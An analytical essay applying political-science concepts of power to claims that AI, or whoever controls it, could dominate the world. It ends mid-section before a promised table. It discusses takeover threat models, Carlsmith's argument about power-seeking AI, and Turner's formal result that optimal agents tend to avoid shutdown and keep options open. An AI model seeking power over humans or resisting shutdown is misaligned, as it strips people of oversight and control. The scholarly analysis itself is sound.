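# Concepts of Power in Arguments about AI Dominance

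## What is claimed when AI is said to dominate, and how power is defined

Some writers argue that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or whoever controls one, could come to dominate the world. This is a claim about power, a concept that sociologists, political scientists and scholars of international relations have debated for generations. There has been little contact between their work and the literature on AI dominance. The philosopher David Thorstad observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that few versions of the argument that AI will seek power discuss at any length what "power" means.

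### The two forms of the claim

The claim that AI will dominate can mean that an AI system itself comes to dominate humanity, or that a state, a firm or a small group uses AI it controls to dominate everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) found both versions among the expert statements they surveyed in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

The version of the claim in which humans win is called the "dominance doctrine". It starts from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. According to the doctrine, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's advantage compounds and rivals cannot catch up. The leader then uses the same systems for military research, gains the means to disable its opponents' defences with little or no loss to itself, and can stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force.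 *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

The "extinction doctrine", in which the AI wins, largely shares these expectations about the pace and reach of the technology. Unlike proponents of the dominance doctrine, its proponents expect that operators will not keep control of what they build. They think humanity will end up extinct or permanently disempowered, either through a sudden takeover or because people hand over one economic and political function after another. Thorstad sets out a stepwise argument of this kind by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Systems with the aims their makers intended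 will be much harder to build than systems that only look attractive to deploy. Some of the latter will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe.

Both forms often borrow the term "decisive strategic advantage" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites his definition, a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". Other writers have since defined the term differently.

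These claims are easy to confuse with milder ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that surveillance, prediction and persuasion by AI may expand the influence of whoever runs the systems, even if the AI never acts independently. It adds that concentrated influence does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

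### Two definitions of power

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that one party to a social relationship is "in a position to carry out his own will" even when others resist, whatever that probability rests on. Weber found this concept almost too broad to use, since any personal quality and any combination of circumstances might put someone in such a position. He therefore also defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* or "imperative control", as the probability that a given group will obey a command with a given content. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has imperative control only if its managers can give the other banks orders and expect them to carry those orders out as orders. Similarly, a firm that sold the only chips good enough for training advanced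 AI could dictate terms to its customers without having imperative control over them.

Most later work starts from the definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957), in which one actor, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can get B to act in a way that B otherwise would not. Dahl reached this definition by contrasting two cases. In the first, someone stands on a street corner and "commands" all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. Nobody would call this power, because the drivers would have kept to the right anyway. In the second, a police officer at a junction orders traffic that normally goes straight ahead to turn, and it does. The officer has power over the drivers because they would not have turned without the order. Attributing power to A therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened without A.

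Dahl confined the power relation to people and to human groupings such as offices, governments and nation-states. His definition therefore covers a state that uses AI against other states, but it must be extended to cover an AI system as A, the party that holds power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes that extension for an AI that advises a person. It treats what would happen by default as Dahl's "otherwise" and measures the extent of the AI's power by the rate of compliance with its advice, a calculation that does not require A to be human.

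Whether power requires intention is harder to settle. Weber's actor has a will to carry out. Dahl stated in 1957 that the measure of power did not depend on what A intended, but David Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that to "get" someone to do something already implies purpose in ordinary English. The question matters for AI because a system's recommendations may shift the habits of millions of people without the system having any such aim. The system has power over those people only if power does not require intention; otherwise it merely affects them. Baldwin's answer in *Power and International Relations* seems the most workable. He holds that a causal concept of power can cover both cases, provided that the analyst keeps intended and unintended effects apart.

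Scholars call power a contested concept. Stefano Guzzini's *Power analysis* (2010) argues that this is because its rival definitions share no single root meaning, and each depends on the theory in which it is used. People who disagree about how politics works, or about which kinds of influence need justifying, therefore also disagree about what counts as power.

### How much power: Dahl's measure

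Dahl turned the comparison with "otherwise" into a subtraction. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does *x* if A takes a certain action, and *p*₂ the probability that B does *x* if A does not. The amount of A's power, which Dahl labelled *M* after Weber's *Macht*, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

In an invented example, a ministry's purchasing office would choose a certain contractor with probability 0.2 if left alone, and with probability 0.9 if its AI adviser recommends that contractor. The adviser's power over the office on this matter is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the two probabilities are equal, *M* is zero and the adviser has no power, however often the office does what it recommends. *M* reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does *x* at A's prompting and would never do it otherwise. *M* can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who goes swimming whenever a parent asks him to stay home and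 mow the lawn, but would have stayed home if nobody had asked.

One of Dahl's examples shows how much a teacher's power over a student, *M*, depends on the means the teacher uses. The student, Jones, has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher politely asks Jones to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred, so *M* is zero. If the teacher instead threatens to fail Jones in the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and *M* is 0.98.

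Subtracting the initial probability of compliance also helps avoid judging power by success alone. Baldwin, in *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), compares a nation that raises the probability of another's compliance from 0.1 to 0.9 but, through bad luck, doesn't get it with one that raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and does. The first has more power because it raised the probability by 0.8 rather than 0.1, although the second looks more powerful because it succeeded. Deterrence makes those who practise it look more powerful than they are for the same reason, since it usually aims to prevent something that was already unlikely, such as a nuclear attack.

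Dahl attached two conditions. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. Both conditions matter in practice. Suppose that a company president announces policies and the senior staff always comply, but the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president first. Because the proposals came before the announcements, the power belongs to the head of sales rather than the president. The same reasoning would apply if the policies came from software.

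A related problem, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon, affected his own study of the United States Senate. The study measured senators' influence by their votes, so a senator who merely guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would have ranked near the top. AI systems are often good at this kind of guessing. An assistant that predicts what a board is about to decide and then recommends it would have all its recommendations accepted without having any power over the board. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of power until someone establishes what the board would have done without the recommendations.

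### What a statement about power has to name

*M* always belongs to a particular A, B and response. Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan, whose *Power and Society* (1950) began the modern analysis of power as a relation, regarded statements about A's power over B as virtually meaningless unless they specified which part of B's behaviour A affects, and Dahl agreed. The political scientist Jack Nagel, whom Baldwin quotes, explained why by comparing power to causation. "X causes" is plainly incomplete because it leaves out the effect, and if power is a kind of causation, "X has power" is incomplete for the same reason, even though it sounds like a complete thought.

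The *scope* of an actor's power is the set of matters on which it has power, and the *domain* is the set of agents over whom it has power. Baldwin illustrates scope with Japan, which may have more influence on economic than on military questions, and domain with Russia, whose influence reaches fewer countries than the Soviet Union's did. An actor's power depends on what the agents in its domain want as well as on how many there are. Guzzini, following Baldwin, notes that a gun gives its holder no power over someone who wishes to die.

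An analyst should also name the means by which power is exercised. Baldwin divides the means that states use into symbolic, economic, military and diplomatic. He counts supplying information as symbolic, so an AI adviser would belong in that category.

Students of power largely ignored cost until the economist John Harsanyi brought it into the definition in 1962. Harsanyi counted both what it costs A to exert influence and what it costs B to refuse. Baldwin, writing during the Vietnam War, used the war to illustrate both. If the United States had achieved its aims there only by causing anarchy at home, few people would have thought the attempt well judged. North Vietnam might be unable to make the Americans leave, but it could make staying more costly. Proponents of the dominance doctrine do address this, boldly claiming that the leader could neutralise its opponents at low cost. Much of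 the doctrine's force depends on that claim, because a state that could disarm its rivals only by losing its own cities would hold a far less usable kind of power.

### Having power and using it

Power is a capacity that can exist without anyone exercising it. Nicholas Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, calls the failure to see this the exercise fallacy. The United States did not achieve its goals in Vietnam, yet few people would conclude that it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Weber's wording allows for unexercised power, since an actor need only be *in a position* to prevail. Dahl's measure does too, because *p*₁ depends on what B would do *if* A acted, even if A never does.

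The international relations theorist John Mearsheimer rejected Dahl's concept of power because, he argued, it lets power exist only while a state is exercising it, so nobody could measure power until the outcome was known. Baldwin replies that this is wrong because estimating a capability in advance may be difficult but is not impossible.

Unused power can still have effects, because people adjust to what they expect a stronger party to want. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937. Dahl later revised the definition so that A's preferences, and not only A's actions, could count as causing a change in B's behaviour. Under the revised definition, if a government drops a policy because it expects the owner of a superintelligent AI to object, it is subject to that owner's power, even if the owner has never mentioned the policy.

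Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage likewise describes something an actor *has*. The advantage must be sufficient to enable world domination, but an actor could have it and not use it, so restraint would not show that the advantage was missing. This also makes the claim hard to check. Kitchen notes that verifying that power exists means pointing to its successful effects. Nobody has yet held a decisive strategic advantage, so there are no effects to point to, and defenders of the claim have to argue from the capabilities they expect the AI to have.

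### "The AI would be more powerful than us"

In conversation, people often make the dominance claim with a sentence of this kind, which identifies two parties loosely and leaves nearly everything else unspecified. Here are two invented ways of completing it.

| What the sentence leaves open | A modest completion | A completion that amounts to dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the power? | One AI model that advises a ministry | All copies of a superintelligent AI, acting together |
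| Over whom? | The ministry's purchasing staff | Every government and armed force |
| On what matters? | The choice of contractors | Any matter the AI cares about, including its own shutdown |
| By what means? | Recommendations | Weapons, cyberattacks, control of industry, persuasion |
| At what cost? | Almost none to either side | Little to the AI, ruinous to anyone who resists |
| How much? | Raises the probability of compliance from 0.2 to 0.9 | Raises it from near 0 to near 1, against resistance |

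The sentence also leaves open whether the AI would use its power or only hold it, and whether "powerful" means power *over* people or the power *to* get things done. The word "more" is difficult too. Dahl could bring ten students to class for a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought that no one could say which had more power without being prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable, because no valid scale combines the number of people affected, the range of things they can be made to do and the change in probability. Saying that an AI is "more powerful than us" requires either such a scale or a single contest, such as a war or an attempt at shutdown, in which the AI and humanity have incompatible goals and one of them prevails.

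Both completions could come true. A ministry could test the modest one next month by withholding the adviser's recommendations at random. A positive result would provide very little evidence for the other completion, because every entry in its column is different and each difference needs its own argument.

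## Power as resources and power as outcomes

Anyone who calls one party "more powerful" than another has to decide what to measure. In *Three Approaches to the Measurement of Power in International Relations* (1976), the political scientist Jeffrey Hart grouped methods of measuring power by the kind of control they measure. Some scholars measure control over resources, such as soldiers, steel or money. Others, like Dahl, measure control over actors. Hart preferred to measure control over events and outcomes, because outcomes in world politics often depend on several states acting together, which is hard to see when looking at one pair of actors at a time.

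The same party can rank differently on resources, control over actors and control over outcomes. A government that owns the largest AI data centre in its region is rich in resources, but it has little control over actors if its neighbours ignore its wishes. It may still have a large influence on an outcome, such as a regional safety standard, if a coalition built by others needs its vote.

Arguments about AI dominance usually start from resources, such as greater intelligence or more compute (the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI systems). They end with an outcome, control of the world. These arguments therefore depend heavily on how resources turn into outcomes, which political scientists call conversion.

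### Counting what states have

Realists, who explain world politics by states' competition for security, usually measure power by resources. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), ranked states by their combined score on population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), distinguished latent power, meaning the wealth and population a state can use to build armed forces, from military power, which is mainly the army and the air and naval forces that support it.

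Realists hold that states watch their relative power and arm or ally against any state that has too much of it. This theory works only if a state's different assets can be added up into one total, as a firm's assets can be added up in money. Guzzini calls this a "lump" concept of power.

Realists have a good practical reason to measure power by resources rather than outcomes. A defence ministry that must decide whether to fear its neighbour can count the neighbour's tanks before any war has been fought. Mearsheimer adds that if "powerful" simply means "victorious", saying that a state won because it was powerful explains nothing. He accepts that the better-equipped side sometimes loses because of poor strategy, weak resolve, bad weather or disease, and concludes that power and outcomes are different.

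Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, went as far as writing a formula for national power in 1975:

*P* = (*C* + *E* + *M*) × (*S* + *W*)

Here *C* stands for population and territory, *E* for economic capability, *M* for military capability, *S* for strategic purpose and *W* for the will to pursue it. Cline calculated 35 units for the United States and 67.5 for the Soviet Union. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), points out that Cline gave high marks for *S* to countries with clear plans for expansion, with 0.8 for the Soviet Union and 0.3 for the United States. Because *S* and *W* multiply everything else, the two terms that are hardest to measure can greatly change the result. The formula also gives each country a single number, regardless of what it is trying to do and to whom.

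### Baldwin's case against counting

Predictions based on resources often fail, and Baldwin named this "the paradox of unrealized power". The standard example is the American defeat in Vietnam. A common explanation is that the United States had the means to win but failed to convert them into victory because it lacked the skill or the will to use them. Baldwin thinks it more likely that analysts had misjudged what those means were good for, and he compares the loser to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker."

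Baldwin objects to the conversion explanation mainly because it protects analysts from ever being wrong. However badly they estimated a country's resources, they can blame its defeat on clumsy or timid leaders. Guzzini likewise says the trouble with this kind of analysis is "that it cannot go wrong". Baldwin would count skill as another resource and include the probability of successful conversion in the estimate from the start.

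The dispute is about fungibility, which is how easily a resource that gives power on one matter can be used on another. Money is highly fungible. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange that ability for leadership of the developing world. Baldwin allows that some political resources are more widely useful than others, and puts money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats near the top. None of these is nearly as fungible in politics as money is in a market. The French scholar Raymond Aron had already argued that economists can place competing wants on one scale only because money exists, and that world politics has no equivalent.

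A resource can also be a liability. Baldwin remarks that threatening voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a New Haven mayoral election. Storing up power therefore differs from saving money. Savings help with almost any financial misfortune, but preparing to dominate the world by force may make it harder to win anyone's loyalty. Baldwin therefore wants analysts to assume that a resource is useful only for particular purposes until someone shows otherwise. He compares the analyst to an architect, who cannot say whether there is enough material without knowing whether it is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

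Waltz's own comment on Vietnam comes close to this view. Waltz wrote that calling a militarily strong state feeble because it cannot bring order to a minor one is like calling a pneumatic hammer weak because it is unsuitable for drilling teeth. Waltz was defending the state's strength, but the comparison implies that strength depends on the task.

Guzzini notes, however, that Baldwin's approach allows very little prediction, because the analyst must study each situation separately, including what the parties value. Realists also reply that diplomats have often agreed on rough measures of power. Guzzini answers that such agreements are conventions, which last only as long as the parties accept them.

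Intelligence is the obvious candidate for an exception to Baldwin's rule, since it is useful for nearly everything. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), by a group of OpenAI staff, observes that the leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. This gives the idea some support, because it shows that AI capability carries over from one kind of task to another. But achieving political purposes also depends on what other people want and will tolerate. Advanced AI can also become a liability in Baldwin's sense. Pruet and colleagues argue that if a country's rivals believe its next system will give it a decisive advantage, they have a stronger incentive to attack before the system is finished.

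### Two errors about power

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss described two errors, both named by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, that help explain why the sides in this dispute misunderstand each other. The *exercise fallacy*, which Kitchen warns against, equates a power with its use. An unopened bottle of whisky has the power to intoxicate even though it isn't exercising it. The *vehicle fallacy* equates a power with whatever gives rise to it. Whisky can intoxicate because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is the vehicle of that power and not the power itself.

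Morriss treats power as a capacity, which nobody can observe directly. Lists of resources and records of past results are both evidence of that capacity, but either can mislead. He calls it the vehicle fallacy to treat a list of resources, or "vehicles", such as tanks and GDP as a measure of power, and the exercise fallacy to look only at who won.

People make both errors about AI. They confuse a vehicle with a power when they call the model with the best test scores "the most powerful", at least if they mean the word politically. They commit the exercise fallacy when they infer that AI gives nobody much power because it has not yet transformed the economy.

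### When 49 votes are worth no more than one

In voting, a count of resources can differ greatly from power even when everyone agrees on the count and follows the rules. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, 1954) proposes a way to calculate the difference. The method considers every order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, exactly one voter, called the *pivotal* voter, brings the total up to the quota needed to win. A voter's share of power is the fraction of orders in which he or she is pivotal.

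Take three shareholders, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a quota of 51.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, **99** | B |
| A, C, B | 50, **51** | C |
| B, A, C | 49, **99** | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, **100** | A |
| C, A, B | 1, **51** | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, **100** | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their shares of power are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because either one can complete a majority with A, while B and C together have only 50 votes and cannot win without A.

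Small transfers of votes have large effects on power. If A gives one vote to C, the holdings become 49, 49 and 2. Any two shareholders can then reach 51, so each of the three has a third of the power. If A instead buys one vote from B, A has 51 and can decide every question alone. As A's holding rises from 49 to 50 to 51, its share of power rises from one third to two thirds to all.

The calculation treats every order as equally likely, so it ignores alliances and grudges. Compute also differs from votes, so nothing about AI follows directly from the example. But the example is relevant to a claim that many people find implausible, that a narrow lead in AI could be decisive. A narrow lead can be decisive when the outcome depends on reaching a threshold. A very large holding that falls short of the threshold may also add nothing, as B's extra 48 votes do.

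It is not settled whether contests over AI contain such thresholds. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between AI capabilities that improve gradually as resources grow and capabilities that jump. In their example of a jump, some moves in war, such as rerouting supplies, look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. A side that can reliably plan further ahead than that can set traps the other side cannot see. Its advantage would appear suddenly once its planning passed the necessary depth, even if its compute had grown smoothly.

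### Beckley's net measure

The political scientist Michael Beckley agrees with measuring power by resources but thinks most scholars count the wrong ones. *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that gross figures such as GDP and military spending don't subtract what a country has to spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Beckley thinks power depends on what is left after that spending, which may be very little in a poor country with a huge population, even if its economy is enormous.

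Good data on these costs do not go back far, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough substitute. Suppose one country has a GDP of $10 trillion and a billion people, or $10,000 per person, and another has a GDP of $5 trillion and 100 million people, or $50,000 per person. The first country has twice the GDP of the second but scores lower on Beckley's measure. With GDP in trillions of dollars and GDP per person in thousands, the first scores 10 × 10 = 100 and the second scores 5 × 50 = 250.

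Beckley tested the measure on several long rivalries between a country with more gross resources and one with more net resources: China against Britain and later Japan, Russia against Germany before 1917, and the Soviet Union, which led on some gross indicators, against the United States. The country with more net resources came out ahead each time. The measure also predicted the winners of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross indicators did. When Beckley substituted it for the usual indicators in recent studies from leading journals, it fitted the data better in most of them.

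This supports the realists, because it shows that a simple count of resources made in advance can predict outcomes better than chance, and that a better count improves the predictions. But even the better count fails in some cases. The United States had more gross resources than North Vietnam and far more net resources, and still lost. The tests also concern wars and disputes, and a measure that predicts who wins wars may not predict who gets their way over trade or technical standards.

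Beckley's distinction carries over well to AI. Most comparisons of national compute are gross, because they count chips that are busy serving customers and could not be diverted without some loss. Pruet and colleagues propose two figures that governments could track. "National Inference Compute" would be the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity being ready. A country with a high rate of output but a latency of two years might do badly in a crisis against a rival that has fewer chips but whose armed forces already use them.

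### From compute to a political outcome

The usual measures of AI progress all measure resources. Benchmark scores record how many test questions a model gets right, and compute shares record who has the hardware. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models released since then can work on much longer tasks.

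That is extraordinarily fast growth in a resource, but several more things have to happen for it to produce a political outcome. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sets out most of them in a lecture for the World Bank (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*). He divides the path of a technology into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation, each with its own speed limits. The table adds a final step, in which other people respond.

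| Step | What has to happen | What could break the link | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to capability | A developer turns hardware into a better model | Investment in the wrong technical path; rivals matching the result with less compute | Benchmarks, time horizons |
| Capability to product | The model does real work reliably | Frequent errors; tests that do not resemble the job | Trials of people working with and without it |
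| Product to use | Staff rely on it for things that matter | Slow learning, distrust, safety rules | Surveys of use |
| Use to organisational strength | A firm, ministry or army reorganises around it | Laws, procurement, bottlenecks elsewhere | Economic or military performance |
| Strength to outcome | Other parties give way | They adopt AI too, form alliances, bear the cost, or want things that the strength cannot affect | A comparison with what they would otherwise have done |

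Narayanan illustrates the second step by noting that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. METR's measure raises a related difficulty, since a model with a time horizon of one hour fails half of the tasks of that length. This matters little where failures do little harm and are easy to spot, as is often the case in programming, but it matters a great deal in a military operation that cannot be repeated. Narayanan illustrates the fourth step with the electrification of factories, which brought the expected benefits only after owners had reorganised their plants around electric motors.

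A chain of this kind can be stronger or weaker than it looks, depending on whether its links are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds with probability 0.8. If they are independent, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. But if a model good enough to secure the first link also helps with the later ones, raising the probability of each to 0.95, the chain holds with probability 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.65. Most of the disagreement about AI and power is about how much capability at the start of the chain makes the later links more likely to hold.

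### Is intelligence the right thing to look at?

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think that it can repair few of them. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the effects of AI depend on power rather than intelligence, which is poorly defined and does not lie on a single scale. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment. This is *power to*, an agent's ability to bring about results it wants, whether or not anyone else is affected. People today hardly differ biologically from their ancestors of many thousands of years ago, but accumulated knowledge and tools now let them alter the planet's climate. If human power comes from technology, comparing AI with an unaided human brain is beside the point, because the humans in any real contest will also have technology, including AI.

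Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the thesis in causal terms. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and a long chain of causes separates a gain in capability from its effect on society. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, for reasons other than a shortage of good engineers.

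The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) by criticizing a popular definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Patel observes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Because it equates intelligence with power, the claim that a superintelligent AI would be powerful becomes trivially true. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, it is only loosely connected to power. Physicists do not run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Rulers are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Patel does not deny that an AI could have a politician's skills, but argues that training AI on coding and similar work does not reliably produce them.

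Patel's point about definitions seems right, and it rules out one quick argument for AI dominance. But the Trevithick example supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Patel adds that Britain had a great many people like Trevithick, which helped it build an empire. Intelligence may therefore give a society that has plenty of it a great deal of power, even if it gives a single inventor little. A reader extends this point to AI in a reply to Patel, arguing that thousands of nearly identical copies of a capable AI, pursuing the same goals, would be more like a society than a lone genius.

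### Replies to the "normal technology" view

*AI as Normal Technology* infers from AI's gradual effects that it will be continuous with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects will be gradual at first but calls this inference a non sequitur, because a process can start slowly and then speed up. The objection is sound, but it shows only that continuity is not guaranteed. To show that a break with the past is likely, one would also have to explain what would change.

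*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for slow adoption along with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that a sufficiently advanced AI could learn on the job, adapt itself to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Earlier technologies such as electricity could not do this, so their adoption had to wait for people to learn how to use them. The proposal is the best argument for treating the links in the chain as dependent on each other, and it probably works for links that consist of skilled work, such as connecting a model to old software or retraining staff. It works less well for links that depend on permission, because a regulator still decides when to approve an application, however quickly an AI drafts it.

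Another reply to the argument about tools is that if power comes from mastering tools rather than from biology, a system that masters tools can acquire power as humans did. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that humans will have the same tools, and that better AI raises human ability as well. That answer assumes the AI keeps working for humans. It is reassuring about one person with AI facing another, but much less so about humans facing an AI that has stopped cooperating. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on separate arguments that keeping control of AI is feasible.

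Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption to cause harm. Their case that society can cope with attackers rests on the balance between offence and defence and on building resilience. Slow adoption is therefore evidence that the economic effects of AI will be slow, but poor evidence that nobody will do great damage with it.

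The obstacles in the table affect the two forms of the dominance claim differently. A state that wants to dominate others through AI has to get its armed forces and ministries to use it, and faces every one of these obstacles. An AI acting on its own, or a small group with no bureaucracy to persuade, can skip several of them. But destruction is the outcome it can most easily achieve this way. Getting billions of people to keep obeying requires either a working administration or machines that can replace one, and that brings back many of the obstacles.

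### The evidence from 2026

The year's evidence on capability favours those who expect rapid change. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors noted that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines and that toy operating systems are common student projects. They still counted it as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

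Evidence on adoption is harder to interpret. People who expect rapid change often cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within about two months of its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In his lecture, Narayanan said that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it accounts for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Effects on the wider economy are fainter. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's risks but agrees that its effects on the labour market are slow. His reasons were that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment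 and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

These figures have more than one possible explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that economic effects would be weak if integration were slow, but also early in a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates while firms reorganise and then climbs steeply. Those who expect AI to remove its own obstacles add that data from before such AI exists cannot test their prediction. That is fair, but it means that only argument supports the prediction for now.

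The armed forces matter most for the dominance doctrine, and the best recent evidence about them comes from the interviews behind Pruet and colleagues' paper, which OpenAI published in February 2026. The interviewees included former senior Pentagon and White House officials and leaders of American weapons laboratories. They often named adoption as the decisive factor, meaning whether armed forces and institutions can work AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the situation to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee thought leaders had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. These are opinions from a small, mostly American group, not measurements, but they are still useful evidence because OpenAI sells AI and has no obvious reason to stress how hard it is to use.

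Pruet and colleagues also estimated that the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They judged that output on this scale could not yet change the foundations of a nation's power, either because AI was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right methods, but they could not say which. The difference matters because better models would remove the first obstacle but might not help with the second.

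Slow adoption does not necessarily make domination less likely. It delays defenders as well as attackers, and a state that adopts AI faster than its rivals can gain an advantage through conversion even if it does not lead in compute or models. Pruet and colleagues note that much of the debate about when far more capable AI will arrive is now about whether it will take two years or ten. International security institutions change so slowly that either timeline would leave them little time to adapt.

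## Power to act and power over others

In *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished *power to*, the ability to get things done, from *power over* other agents, the kind of relation that Dahl defined. A castaway alone on an island with good tools may have a great deal of *power to* but no *power over* anyone. Morriss comes close to equating *power to* with ability in general.

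Power to act and power over others overlap, because commanding people is one way of getting things done. Power over people is not always bad for them. In *Rethinking Power* (1998), the philosopher Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and to develop their skills and careers. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the team. If the coach's power were illegitimate or unchecked, however, it would be *domination*.

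### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines power roughly as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives" in their environment. This is power to act, and an agent can have it without anyone else losing anything. The definition covers the castaway's tools as well as a dictator's army. Strictly, it describes the things that give an agent power, such as money. Morriss would call these vehicles.

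The premises of Carlsmith's argument, however, are about AI systems that seek "power over humans". To connect power to act with power over humans, Carlsmith argues that humans would try to stop an AI with bad objectives, which would give the AI a reason to work against them, whereas nuclear contamination never tries to avoid being cleaned up. But this is an additional argument about conflict that is not part of the definition of power.

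### Turner's formula

For a formal definition, Carlsmith refers readers to the work of the AI researcher Alexander Turner. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between the states of a simple model world, and each possible goal gives every state a numerical reward. The agent's power in a state *s* is

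POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a goal drawn at random from some distribution, and E is the average over those goals. *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect from *s* if it had that goal. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step.

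Suppose that the agent can move in one step to any of several end states, where it then stays, and that each goal assigns every end state a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to the expected value of the best end state the agent can reach. With one reachable end state, the agent's power is 1/2. With three, the best value is below *x* only if all three values are, which has probability *x*³, so the agent's power rises to 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

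By the same reasoning, the agent has a motive to avoid being switched off. If one of four end states is shutdown and each is equally likely to be the best, the agent does better by staying on under three goals in four. Turner and colleagues prove the much more general result that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

### When one agent's options are another's loss

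The gain from 1/2 to 3/4 leaves nobody worse off, because the model contains only one agent. To see when such a gain would harm someone, we can add a second agent, B, who chooses before the original agent, A. There are still three options. B might take one option for itself and leave A to choose from the other two, as when companies buy up building sites. Or B might choose a single outcome that both agents must live with, such as the future of a planet they share. The table gives the expected value of what A gets.

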